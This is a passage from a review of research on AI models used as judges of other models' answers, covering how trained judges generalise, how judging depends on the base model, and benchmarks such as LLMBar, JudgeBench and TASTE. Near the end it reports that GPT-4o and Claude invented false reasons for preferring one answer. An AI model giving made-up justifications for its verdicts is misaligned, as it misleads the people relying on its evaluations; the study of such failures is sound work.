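Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest early test in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. (This is Hui Huang, not Minlie Huang, who led the position paper discussed in the first section.) The team ran each of four released judges, JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus, on the others' test sets, changing the prompts as little as possible. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained only to compare two answers, Prometheus only to grade a single answer, and Auto-J to do both.

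| | JudgeLM's pairs, accuracy | PandaLM's pairs, accuracy | Auto-J's pairs, agreement | Prometheus's grades, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.61 |
| Prometheus 13B, comparing | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | – |
| Prometheus 13B, grading | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 0.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.64 |
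| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |

Every judge beat GPT-3.5 on its own test set, and Prometheus beat GPT-4. But when Prometheus had to choose between two answers, a format it wasn't trained on, it was right on only 24.6 per cent of JudgeLM's pairs. If a verdict can be one answer, the other or a tie, guessing would get about 33 per cent, so Prometheus probably failed to give a usable verdict in many cases. When Huang and colleagues had it grade each answer separately and then compared the two scores, its accuracy rose to 54.2 per cent. With the same method, it beat JudgeLM and PandaLM on Auto-J's pairs, though both had trained on comparisons. Prometheus had kept some ability to tell good answers from bad, but could use it only when grading one answer at a time.

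A new test set in a familiar format hurt performance much less. JudgeLM scored within a point of PandaLM on PandaLM's own test pairs, and Auto-J scored higher than PandaLM. Auto-J, the only one of the four judges trained on both formats, also graded single answers nearly as well as GPT-3.5. It is larger than JudgeLM and PandaLM, which may explain part of its performance, but the result is an early sign that varied training helps.

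The judges also did poorly on longer conversations. They had been trained on single questions and answers, and on MT-Bench's two-part questions they reached 49 to 55 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for GPT-4.

The judges did worst on LLMBar, the benchmark in which the wrong answer often looks better. On each of its four groups of adversarial pairs, all four judges scored between 17 and 47 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, while GPT-4 scored between 64 and 77. The judges evidently preferred polished answers to ones that followed the instruction. LLMBar exaggerates this weakness somewhat, because Zeng and colleagues had removed adversarial pairs that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right, and PandaLM had learned from GPT-3.5's labels. But even on the 100 ordinary pairs, the four judges scored only 53 to 70 per cent, while GPT-4 scored 94.

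### Prompts that name a criterion

A user who cares only whether an answer is true can tell a prompted judge to ignore everything else. Huang and colleagues used HaluEval, a benchmark of invented facts, to test whether trained judges can follow such an instruction. They told Auto-J and the 7B version of Prometheus to judge factual accuracy, then ran both again with their usual general prompts.

On question answering, Auto-J scored 58.3 per cent with the specific prompt and 59.6 with the general one. Prometheus scored 47.9 and 48.9, and GPT-4 scored 72.5. The specific prompt did not help with summaries, dialogue or toxic language either. This is surprising for Prometheus, because its training data paired each question with its own rubric so that it would learn to follow new rubrics.

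Huang and colleagues conclude that both judges had lost the ability to follow general instructions, but one of their own results does not fit. On SALAD-Bench, a set of safety comparisons, a prompt about safety raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8 to 86.9 per cent, so Auto-J could use some information about the criterion, at least when comparing answers.

The judges were also hard to improve through other prompt changes. When the prompt told JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain before giving a verdict, both still gave the verdict first. Adding worked examples lowered JudgeLM's accuracy from 82.4 to 68.6 per cent on its own test and from 68.2 to 41.1 per cent on PandaLM's. Worked examples also lowered GPT-4's accuracy on PandaLM's test, from 75.8 to 64.9 per cent, so JudgeLM's drop is weaker evidence against trained judges than their failure to explain first.

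### The argument that trained judges are classifiers

Huang and colleagues argue that training a language model on one kind of evaluation with one fixed prompt turns it into a "task-specific classifier". Such a classifier sorts inputs into the labels it saw in training and largely ignores instructions.

They tested this by training three kinds of model on each judge's data. The first was Vicuna 7B, an open-weight chatbot, which wrote its evaluations as text. The second was the same model with a new output layer that produced only a label or a number. The third was DeBERTa, a model about 20 times smaller that reads text but does not generate it.

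| | JudgeLM's pairs, accuracy | PandaLM's pairs, accuracy | Auto-J's pairs, agreement | Prometheus's grades, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, writing | 82.4 | 72.4 | 47.6 | 0.826 |
| Vicuna, labels only | 82.2 | 70.9 | 46.8 | 0.846 |
| DeBERTa, labels only | 81.3 | 72.3 | 31.7 | 0.835 |

DeBERTa performed about as well as the other two models on every test except Auto-J's, where many of the inputs were too long for it. On Prometheus's test, the three models' scores correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with each other and at about 0.63 with GPT-4's. Vicuna's ability to write and follow instructions added almost nothing to its results.

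GPT-4 produced the test labels for JudgeLM and Prometheus, so a high score shows that a model can predict GPT-4's labels, not necessarily that it judges well. On Prometheus's test, DeBERTa predicted the labels better than GPT-4 itself did (0.835 against 0.742), but this doesn't show that DeBERTa is the better judge. GPT-4 wrote the answers in that test to fit particular scores, so they may contain cues that a small classifier can learn.

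GPT-4's labels cannot be the whole explanation, because DeBERTa also matched Vicuna's accuracy on PandaLM's test, which people labelled. But DeBERTa's F1 score was 9 points lower than Vicuna's, and F1 tends to fall when a model does poorly on rare labels such as ties.

The experiment is weaker evidence about training in general. The four datasets date from 2023, and each covers only one or two formats. Huang and colleagues also compared the trained judges with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but not with the same models before training. The judges' failure to change their layout suggests that they had lost some ability, but for most of the failures, it is unclear whether training removed an ability or the small 2023 models never had it.

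### Changing the format, with the untrained model as a control

Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, made the missing comparison for models that judge images. They trained copies of Qwen3-VL-30B, an open-weight model that reads text and images, on six datasets of yes-or-no questions, each about a single image, such as whether it was harmful or whether it matched a description.

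One copy was trained on the correct labels with ordinary fine-tuning. Another was trained with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method described in the previous section. It wrote out its reasoning before each verdict and was rewarded for correct verdicts and for using the required layout. Both copies were then tested on choosing between two images, a task neither had done in training. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label.

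| | Safety of one image (practised) | Safer of two images (new) | Better match of two images (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.8 | 73.1 | 59.4 |
| Fine-tuned on labels | 89.5 | 49.4 | 55.8 |
| Trained with GRPO | 85.2 | 82.2 | 60.6 |

Fine-tuning gave the best score in the format used for training but lowered the model's score in the new format by nearly 24 points. In this case, training clearly removed an ability, even in a model far newer than those of 2023. Using six datasets did not prevent the loss, since they all had the same format.

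The GRPO judge's gain on safety carried over to comparisons, but on matching images to text it scored only about a point above the untrained model. Wu and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with teaching the judge the logic of the task. A simpler possible cause is that the GRPO judge reasoned before giving its verdict, while the fine-tuned judge learned only labels. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations. A judge fine-tuned on good written reasoning might have kept more of its flexibility.

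### Newer models and unseen questions

A critic is trained on answers from the models available at the time, and those models soon go out of date. Singh and colleagues studied how quickly this makes a judge outdated. They treated the judge's input as drawn from two distributions, one of questions and one of responses, so they could change either while holding the other fixed.

The main test used about 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems with known answers. Nine open-weight models answered every problem 20 times each. The weak group was four older or smaller models, including Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which were right 17 to 26 per cent of the time. The strong group was five newer or larger models, including Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, which were right 42 to 50 per cent of the time. Every training pair had a right and a wrong answer from the same model, which kept the judge from relying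 on differences in style between models. The weak and strong sets also used the same questions.

Singh and colleagues then trained judges on one group's answers and tested them on both. Write J_weak for a judge trained on weak models' answers, J_strong for one trained on strong models' answers, and Acc_strong for consistent accuracy on the strong models' answers. The two main measures are

FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

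RefreshAdvantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak).

FutureProof is the change in an old judge's accuracy when it moves to newer answers. RefreshAdvantage is what the developer would gain by training on newer answers instead. For a judge built on Mistral 24B with DPO, on questions it had not seen in training, the figures are

FutureProof = 65.36 − 68.56 = −3.20

RefreshAdvantage = 69.73 − 65.36 = +4.37.

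FutureProof was negative for all three base models and all three training recipes, which Singh and colleagues take as evidence that the judges do not generalise to stronger models. But the untrained Mistral 24B also did worse on the strong models' answers, falling from 40.75 to 38.03 per cent. Averaged over every combination, the trained judges lost 3.6 points and the untrained models lost 3.5. Strong models' mistakes are probably harder to spot, which could account for most of the drop.

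RefreshAdvantage is better evidence because it compares two judges on the same answers. It was positive in every case, from 0.3 to 7.6 points, and was larger when the recipe included DPO than with fine-tuning alone. Judges trained on strong answers were on average about a point worse than J_weak on the old, weak answers, so fresher data did not make them better on all answers. Matching the training answers to the models under test therefore helps moderately. A stale judge is still much better than an untrained one, since J_weak scored 65 per cent on strong answers and the untrained model scored 38.

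Singh and colleagues updated an old judge, J_weak, with one more pass of training on strong models' answers. In the setting that they discuss in the main text, this closed less than half the gap to a newly trained judge for each of the three base models. The update raised Mistral 24B's accuracy on strong answers from 65.4 to 66.1 per cent, compared with 69.7 for a new judge. They report that the update almost removed the advantage of training afresh for two of the base models, but this seems inconsistent with their published scores.

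New questions caused a larger drop than new models did. The Mistral 24B judge trained with DPO on strong answers scored 79.1 per cent on fresh answers to questions from its training set, but 69.7 per cent on new questions. The untrained model scored about 38 per cent on both sets, so difficulty cannot be the reason this time. The judge had probably memorised some of the solutions, and a judge that has memorised the right answer to a maths problem can assess any later attempt without following the reasoning.

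Singh and colleagues also trained separate judges on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. The effects were smaller there, and these judges scored at most 4.5 points lower on unseen questions. Readers of a trained judge's test score should therefore check whether the test questions appeared in training, even if the answers are new.

### New tasks

Judges trained with reinforcement learning sometimes carry over to tasks they weren't trained on. CTRL's critic, which was trained only on programming problems, did fairly well on JudgeBench, which covers a mixture of subjects. But reinforcement learning does not guarantee this. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* reports results on When2Call, a benchmark about whether an AI agent was right to call an outside tool. The measure is consistent accuracy, so guessing scores 25 per cent. RM-R1, a judge trained with reinforcement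 learning, scored 19.9 per cent at 14 billion parameters and 23.9 per cent at 32 billion. Qwen3-8B, which was not trained as a judge, scored 64.8 per cent.

The same Salesforce team trained two judges, called FARE, to grade answers, compare them, find errors in individual steps, and check answers with and without a reference. The larger one scored 76.7 per cent on When2Call, slightly above GPT-5's 75.8. This shows the value of broad training data more than generalisation, because the team had trained the judges on tool-calling examples, made by inserting errors into correct calls.

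FARE also shows that a judge can gain broad ability without reinforcement learning. For each example, the judge writes four evaluations, and the team fine-tunes it on one that reached the correct verdict, then repeats the process on new data. Because the judge learns from its own reasoning, it doesn't have to copy another model's style. The broad training was also a useful starting point for a narrower task, judging the quality of software tests. The larger judge beat its base model by 11.7 points on that task, and training on 15,000 further examples about code added another 10.5.

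Whether training helps on unfamiliar material may depend on how capable the model already is. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares Latxa models with 8 and 70 billion parameters as judges. Fine-tuning improved both judges on data like their training set, but on FLASK, a different benchmark, it improved the smaller judge and made the larger one worse. A weak model has little general judging ability to lose, so narrow training can still improve it.

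### A judge that imitates a panel

*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined imitation with reinforcement learning and got much better results across benchmarks. It began with 20,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and had a panel of strong models judge each one. The models first gave separate verdicts. If they disagreed, each read the others' arguments and could revise its verdict. A final judge settled any remaining disagreement.

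In one example, a user asks how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if 5 shirts take four hours. Both answers say 16 hours. One panellist prefers the second answer because it is clearer. Another points out that the shirts all dry at the same time, so it still takes four hours and both answers are wrong. The final judge calls it a tie. Qian and colleagues kept about 8,500 discussions whose verdict matched the human label, then fine-tuned a single model, Qwen3-14B, to write the whole discussion.

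The model was then trained by reinforcement learning with four rewards. The outcome reward is 1 for a correct verdict, with partial credit for a wrong one, such as 0.7 if most of the imagined panellists were right just before the final judge went wrong. The other three cover whether panellists changed their minds for good reason, whether the discussion was worth having, and whether the text kept to the required layout. Because the model learns the layout quickly, the method keeps adjusting the weights, raising the weight of any reward whose average is below a target and lowering it, more slowly, once the average passes the target.

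The table gives selected results. The first two models are general ones, and the next three are judges that other teams had trained.

| Accuracy, per cent | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.1 | 84.5 | 73.6 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 67.1 | 89.9 | 85.2 | 42.9 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 63.1 | 90.5 | 74.6 | 41.7 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 65.8 | 90.5 | 74.5 | 40.5 |
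| Think-J 32B | 63.7 | 90.5 | 79.8 | 40.2 |
| JudgePanel 14B | 74.5 | 91.3 | 87.5 | 45.6 |
| JudgePanel 14B, adapted | 77.9 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 46.7 |

(The PPE scores are not comparable with those in the previous section, where Llama 3.3 70B scored 65.9 per cent on human preferences. The two teams must have selected or scored the comparisons differently.)

The older specialised judges performed best on RewardBench, a popular benchmark from 2024. On the other three benchmarks, the general-purpose DeepSeek model beat all eight specialised judges in the study. The specialised judges' training had helped them mainly on the kind of test that judge developers usually ran.

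JudgePanel led on all four benchmarks, although its training comparisons came only from ordinary chatbot conversations and included none of the benchmark questions. On RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a judge, the untrained Qwen3-14B scored 72.3 per cent. Fine-tuning on verdicts alone raised this to 76.3, whereas fine-tuning on the panel discussions raised it to 83.8, and reinforcement learning then brought it to 87.5. Most of the gain came from imitating good discussions, and a smaller part came from the rewards.

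The adapted version received a few hundred extra examples for each benchmark from related datasets. Its gains show that a little labelled data can close part of a gap, and that the original judge had not fully carried over to these benchmarks. The general models in the comparison were also old when the work appeared in August 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.7 per cent in Subramanian's test on a smaller set of JudgeBench pairs, so JudgePanel's success does not make it a substitute for the best prompted judges.

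### New criteria, and many at once

Carrying over to new criteria remains harder. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models, which score answers to provide a training signal, on ranking answers for users with different preferences. Most benchmarks assume that everybody wants the same kind of answer, but in this one each request conveyed what the user preferred and came in three wordings. The best model picked the right answer from the candidates only 49.3 per cent of the time.

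Real applications often involve many criteria, and a judge may read each one differently when the others are present. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, studied this with 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Six general models judged 500 exchanges between users and AI systems, considering each rule in a separate call and then all the rules together.

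In one exchange, a parent asks whether it is safe to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep, and the AI replies that it is generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule about regulated advice, but found none when given all 57 rules.

If breaking any rule breaks the whole set, the two procedures should agree. Let a judgment be 1 for a violation, ½ for unsure and 0 for no violation. A judge is inconsistent on a scenario s when

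Y_C(s) ≠ max Y_c(s),

where Y_C is its verdict on the full set and the maximum runs over its separate verdicts on each rule c. With two rules, the six judges were inconsistent in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of scenarios. With all 57, the figure was 40 to 80 per cent.

Some of that growth would happen even if the full-set verdicts were perfect. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a violation in 2 per cent of its separate calls, independently of one another. In a harmless scenario, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98² ≈ 0.04 with two rules, and

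1 − 0.98⁵⁷ ≈ 0.68

with 57. The inconsistency rate therefore can't show whether a judge is too lenient with the full set or too strict with single rules.

The rule-by-rule results are more informative. For 65 to 79 per cent of the rules, depending on the model, the judge's rate of finding violations changed significantly when it was given the full set, and nearly all these changes were towards leniency. Some of the most important rules were affected, including one that requires an AI system to stay within an agreed scope of action. The judges applied the individual rules differently, rather than combining their findings badly. When they had to list a verdict for every rule before the overall one, the overall verdict almost always agreed with the list.

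Requiring this list made three of the models more consistent with their separate verdicts and two less so. Training worked better. Liao and colleagues trained Gemma 4 31B with GRPO, rewarding it when its verdict on the full set of rules matched the one implied by its original separate judgments. On scenarios not used in training, inconsistency fell from 70.9 to 37.5 per cent. The model became more consistent mainly by changing its overall verdicts, 36.4 per cent of which changed, compared with only 3.7 per cent of its judgments of individual rules.

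The training can make a judge stick to its earlier views, but it doesn't correct them if they are wrong. The researchers also got some improvement without training the judge, by having a model rewrite the rules to remove ambiguity. The two best versions stated which rules take priority and when exceptions apply. These versions made 18 and 21 per cent of scenarios consistent and 4 per cent inconsistent.

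### Which kinds of generalisation have improved

The evidence for progress is strongest for evaluation formats. FARE handles five formats because its developers supplied data for all five, and the image judge trained with GRPO handled a format it was not trained on. Narrow fine-tuning risks the collapse that Huang and colleagues found in 2024, as the results of the image judge trained on labels confirm, but developers now know how to avoid much of it.

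Transfer between tasks has also improved, though less reliably. JudgePanel got encouraging results from chatbot data alone, but RM-R1 failed on tool calls, which shows that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce a general judge. Broad data and good written reasoning seem to matter at least as much as the training algorithm.

There is less reason to expect trained critics to carry over to new criteria. General models also struggle to apply many rules consistently, so training is only part of the cause. For new questions and newer answer-writing models, the evidence supports using fresh data more than it supports any particular training method. Singh and colleagues tested fine-tuning and DPO but not reinforcement learning with fresh attempts, so we don't know whether a judge like J1 or JudgePanel would lose accuracy more slowly.

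## How far judging ability depends on the base model

What a general model knows may limit how well any critic built on it can judge, whether the critic is prompted or trained. Researchers disagree about how strict this limit is. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a judge has to solve a problem itself to tell whether an answer is correct. Others argue that some answers are much easier to check than to find. If the first view is right, training a small critic for a difficult subject is largely wasted effort until a better base model is available. Otherwise, a modest critic could supervise a more capable model, as Huang and colleagues' scheme for superalignment requires.

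### Solving and checking

Mathematical proofs best illustrate the first view. Suppose a proof contains the step, "The functions fₙ tend to 0 at every point between 0 and 1, so their integrals also tend to 0." This sounds reasonable but is false in general. Let fₙ equal n between 0 and 1/n, and 0 everywhere else. At any fixed point the values eventually become 0, but the integral is always n × 1/n = 1. A judge that knows neither such counterexamples nor the theorems on when the step is valid will probably accept it, however carefully it reads the proof.

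Factorising a number illustrates the other view. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 can take dozens of trial divisions, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication.

The form of the answer can also determine which case applies. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of questions with known answers, gives a puzzle about three people in a line, each with a different food, nationality and hobby. The person who likes garlic is on the far left. The Thai person is somewhere to the right of the one who likes magic tricks. The Chinese person is between the one who likes cucumber and the one who likes puzzles. What is the Thai person's hobby?

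"Filmmaking" is correct, but a judge who sees only that word has to solve the puzzle to know it. An answer could also set out the whole line:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Garlic | Nectarine | Cucumber |
| Nationality | Japanese | Chinese | Thai |
| Hobby | Puzzles | Magic tricks | Filmmaking |

If the puzzle has a single solution, the judge then only has to check the table against three clues. Asking for a full solution can therefore make an answer easier for the same judge to assess.

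When a judge can't check an answer directly, it can solve the problem itself and compare results. Let q be the share of answers that are right and s the chance that the judge solves the problem. Let m be the chance that, when both the judge and the answer are wrong, they are wrong in the same way. If the judge's success does not depend on whether the answer is right, its accuracy is

q × s + (1 − q) × (1 − (1 − s) × m).

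When q and s are both 0.5, the judge is right 70 per cent of the time if m is 0.2, but only 55 per cent of the time if m is 0.8. Judging answers from a similar model is therefore risky, because the two models are likely to make the same mistakes. If s rises to 0.95, the judge is right 97 per cent of the time at the lower m and 95.5 per cent at the higher, so shared mistakes matter much less once the judge can solve nearly every problem.

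### The tests of 2024

White and colleagues asked whether a model that struggles with a hard question also struggles to judge answers to it. They had GPT-4 Turbo judge its own answers and those of Claude 3 Opus without seeing the correct answers. They prompted it to consider only correctness and to explain its verdict before giving it. The table shows the results for AMC12, an American school mathematics competition, and for logic puzzles like the one above.

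| Per cent | Answers that were right | Answers judged right | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC12, GPT-4 Turbo's answers | 54 | 64 | 38 |
| AMC12, Claude 3 Opus's answers | 56 | 43 | 39 |
| Puzzles, GPT-4 Turbo's answers | 38 | 68 | 42 |
| Puzzles, Claude 3 Opus's answers | 34 | 52 | 46 |

These figures also show which kind of mistake the judge made. For GPT-4 Turbo's own puzzle answers, let a be the percentage of all answers that were wrong but accepted, and r the percentage that were right but rejected. Then

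a + r = 42 and a − r = 68 − 38 = 30,

so a is 36 and r is 6. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 36 of every 62 wrong answers, or 58 per cent, and rejected only 16 per cent of the right ones. It would have made fewer mistakes by rejecting everything.

Since these were GPT-4 Turbo's own answers, it misjudged 16 per cent of the puzzles it had solved and 58 per cent of those it had not. This pattern would be expected if judging requires solving, but also if the judge simply trusted its own answers. The puzzle answers from Claude 3 Opus avoid that problem. By the same calculation, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 59 per cent of the right ones and 48 per cent of the wrong ones, so it could barely tell them apart. Determining whether judging requires solving would take separate error rates on Claude's answers for the puzzles GPT-4 Turbo could and could not solve.

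White and colleagues call their results preliminary and note that a prompt written for hard problems might do better. They also make exceptions for problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, and for judges that are given the correct answer.

Son and colleagues tested the same idea with pairs of answers in KUDGE, a benchmark in Korean and English. For the hard part, they took difficult science questions from the GPQA dataset and had GPT-4o answer each one 32 times. They picked one right and one wrong answer, which gave 99 pairs in each language. No model chose correctly more than 70 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50 per cent. The best model, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 65 per cent in English and 54 per cent in Korean, compared with 83 and 71 per cent on easier questions.

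Only open-weight models took this part of the test, so it does not show how well the best hosted models of 2024 would have done. Some of the scores are also too low to be explained by lack of ability. Skywork-Reward-27B, a model that gives scores without writing critiques, chose correctly on 82 per cent of the easy English pairs but only 10 per cent of the hard ones. Son and colleagues suggest that such models did badly because they were small, but random guessing would be right about half the time. Either some feature of the wrong answers raised their scores or there was a fault in the data. KUDGE's hard questions therefore probably measured more than whether the judges knew enough science.

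### What has changed by 2026

Judges have since become much better at questions with definite answers. On JudgeBench, scores rose from about two-thirds for GPT-4o in Norman and colleagues' test to about 95 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 in Subramanian's, most likely because current models can solve most of the questions themselves.

Subramanian's results with and without reasoning support this explanation. Letting GPT-5.6 reason before its verdict raised its accuracy by almost 9 points on JudgeBench but by less than 2 on LLMBar, where the judge mostly has to notice which answer follows the instruction. LLMBar left less room for improvement, since even experts disagree about some of its pairs, but one would still expect this difference if reasoning helps the judge work out the answer.

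The improvement doesn't settle the original dispute. Testing whether a judge can evaluate answers to problems it cannot solve requires such problems, and JudgeBench contains fewer of them for each new generation of models. The 2024 results help explain why judges fail, but they are a poor guide to which questions will be hard for a current model.

### Larger and newer base models

A user who wants a better judge can switch to a larger model or a newer version of the current one. In July 2026, Yang, Hou and Yang tested both choices in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. They prompted four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 models.

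They compared neighbouring sizes and releases with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs on which one judge is right and the other wrong. Suppose an old and a new judge differ in this way on 60 of LLMBar's 419 pairs, with the new judge right on 35 and the old one on 25. The new judge has a net gain of 10 pairs, or 2.4 percentage points. If the judges were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in four, so the gain could easily be luck.

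After correction for 18 such tests, the only significant gains came from the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, on LLMBar and on Chatbot Arena votes. None of the MiniMax releases was significantly better than the one before. The next table compares the smallest and largest Qwen3 models with the best judge on each dataset, which always came from another model family.

| Per cent correct | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge |
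|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3 | 67.8 | 90.0 (GLM-5.1) |
| PandaLM's comparisons | 77.9 | 76.9 | 85.7 (MiniMax-M2.7) |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 62.5 | 68.8 | 74.2 (mimo-v2-pro) |
| Grades for technical support answers | 59.5 | 53.0 | 68.0 (GLM-5.1) |

Size may still matter above 4 billion parameters despite these results. The 4B model scored 61.7 per cent on LLMBar, and the 32B model scored six points higher. With 419 pairs, a gain of that size, spread over two steps, can easily fail to reach significance. The best judge scored another 22 points above the 32B model.

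The benefit of a larger base model depended on the task. On PandaLM's comparisons, a model 19 times as large was no better, even though other judges scored higher. A larger base model seems to help most when the wrong answer is designed to mislead, as in LLMBar, but four datasets are too few to be sure.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, October 2026) studied newer versions more closely. The judges graded how relevant passages were to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3, and human assessors had already graded the same passages. The researchers used two prompts and kept each one fixed while changing only the model. One prompt asked directly for a grade. With the other, the judge rated how well the passage answered each of a list of questions about the query, and the ratings were then converted into a grade.

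| First set of queries | Direct prompt, exact grade (per cent) | Direct prompt, correlation with people | Question list, exact grade (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 45.1 | 0.59 | 44.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 54.1 | 0.60 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.8 | 0.61 | 39.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 35.1 | 0.58 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1 | 0.54 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.1 | 0.54 | 56.4 |

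Newer model versions were not consistently better at judging. With the direct prompt, newer versions of GPT and Qwen were much less likely than older ones to give exactly the same grade as a person, but with the question list both improved. Yu and colleagues repeated the Gemini Flash tests three times and got almost identical results, so random variation is unlikely to explain the differences.

With the direct prompt, the correlations changed by at most 0.03 in these comparisons, even when exact agreement fell by more than 20 points. Lowering every grade by one point leaves a judge's correlation unchanged but can greatly reduce exact agreement. The newer GPT and Qwen models therefore seem to distinguish relevant from irrelevant passages about as well as the older ones, but to use the four grades differently. A user could recover much of the lost agreement by comparing the new judge's grades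 with a sample of human ones and adjusting the cut-offs.

A model's average performance can also improve while some individual judgments get worse. Yu and colleagues found that, with the direct prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better overall than version 3.1, but 5.7 per cent of judgments went from right to wrong. The causes they identify include overly strict readings of the criteria and matching keywords without regard to meaning.

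Yu and colleagues' design may put newer models at a disadvantage. They used the oldest model in each family to write the question lists, then gave the same lists to all its successors. This isolates changes in grading, but a user who upgrades could also use the new model to write better questions.

### Judgments that nobody can check

Some judgments have no correct answer to compare with, even in principle. TASTE, the benchmark of AI safety proposals, is the most direct test of how general models handle them. The best model matched researchers on 60 per cent of pairs of proposals. To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals answering 45 questions. Ten researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

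Experts often disagree about such proposals. Before discussion, researchers' preferences matched only 53 per cent of the time, close to chance. After discussion, and counting only strongly confident researchers, agreement rose to 68 per cent. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Each label is that researcher's preference. The 77 per cent estimate for human experts comes from comparing these labels with other researchers' scores on 85 pairs.

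With 92 pairs, the results are imprecise. The standard error of the best model's score is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 92) ≈ 0.05,

so a 95 per cent interval runs from about 50 to 70 per cent. The real uncertainty is larger because the pairs reuse 50 proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, may thus be barely better than chance, though it is probably below the human estimate.

Some of the models' errors do not seem to come from missing knowledge. Reversing the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs that shared a question, but there were only 18 such pairs. More thinking raised Fable 5's score from 48 to 60 per cent. Fable 5 was the only model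 that improved with more thinking both when comparing proposals and when scoring them individually.

Examples of researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models often used the examples to guess which techniques a particular researcher liked, which is a poor way to learn what makes a proposal good.

Sarah Wang reran TASTE in November 2026 and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Models' progress on problems with definite answers had evidently not carried over to this test. But with so few pairs, a score slightly below 50 per cent is not good evidence that a model's taste is worse than random.

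It is also unclear whether the researchers' preferences are a good standard. They had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before the discussion. A reader of Baig and colleagues' summary on the forum LessWrong objected that both the people and the models lacked the resources, such as web search, to form a considered opinion. Models that agreed with the researchers would be useful stand-ins for them, but would not necessarily pick the research that turns out best.

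*TastyBench* has models predict how quickly papers will gain citations instead of asking for opinions. Leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, were poor at this too, though the benchmark's developers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of good research.

*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) shows why such tests should look at rankings as well as scores. It compared AI judges with a panel of human reviewers on scientific proposals. GPT-4.1 was nearly as close to the panel's scores as a single human reviewer, but worse at ranking proposals on the same question, with a Kendall's tau of 0.42 compared with the reviewer's 0.57. If a panel gives three proposals 3.4, 3.5 and 3.6, a judge that gives them 3.6, 3.5 and 3.4 is off by only 0.13 points on average but reverses their order.

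### References, tools and tests

When a judge model lacks the information it needs to assess an answer, the most direct remedy is to provide that information. Given a reference answer, the judge can compare answers instead of solving the problem itself. This prevented most of GPT-4's judging failures on maths questions in Zheng and colleagues' test.

A second answer can help in a similar way. Son and colleagues had a person insert false information into good answers to Korean questions, and kept 54 altered answers that three reviewers all recognised as wrong. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded these answers alone, each found the error in only 9. When they saw the original answer beside the altered one, GPT-4o found 26 and Claude found 32. The models must already have had some of the relevant knowledge, but needed the comparison to locate the errors. They also invented false reasons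 for preferring one version, in 13 and 16 cases respectively. Son and colleagues point out that a user rarely has a nearly identical correct answer available for comparison.

Running code can supply facts that neither the judge nor the author of the answer knew. In the file-opening example, a test could create a link inside `/safedir` that points outside it, then check whether the function follows the link. The judge then only has to read the result, but the person or model writing the test has to think of testing links, which takes much the same knowledge as finding the fault by reading the code.

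Search helps a judge check facts in much the same way, as long as the judge can recognise a reliable source and see how it bears on the answer. None of these aids can settle every question about quality. White and colleagues give a travel guide to Hawaii as an example of a task with no definite correct answer. A judge could look up whether a beach is open to the public, but not whether the guide as a whole is the best one for a reader.

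### What training adds to the base model

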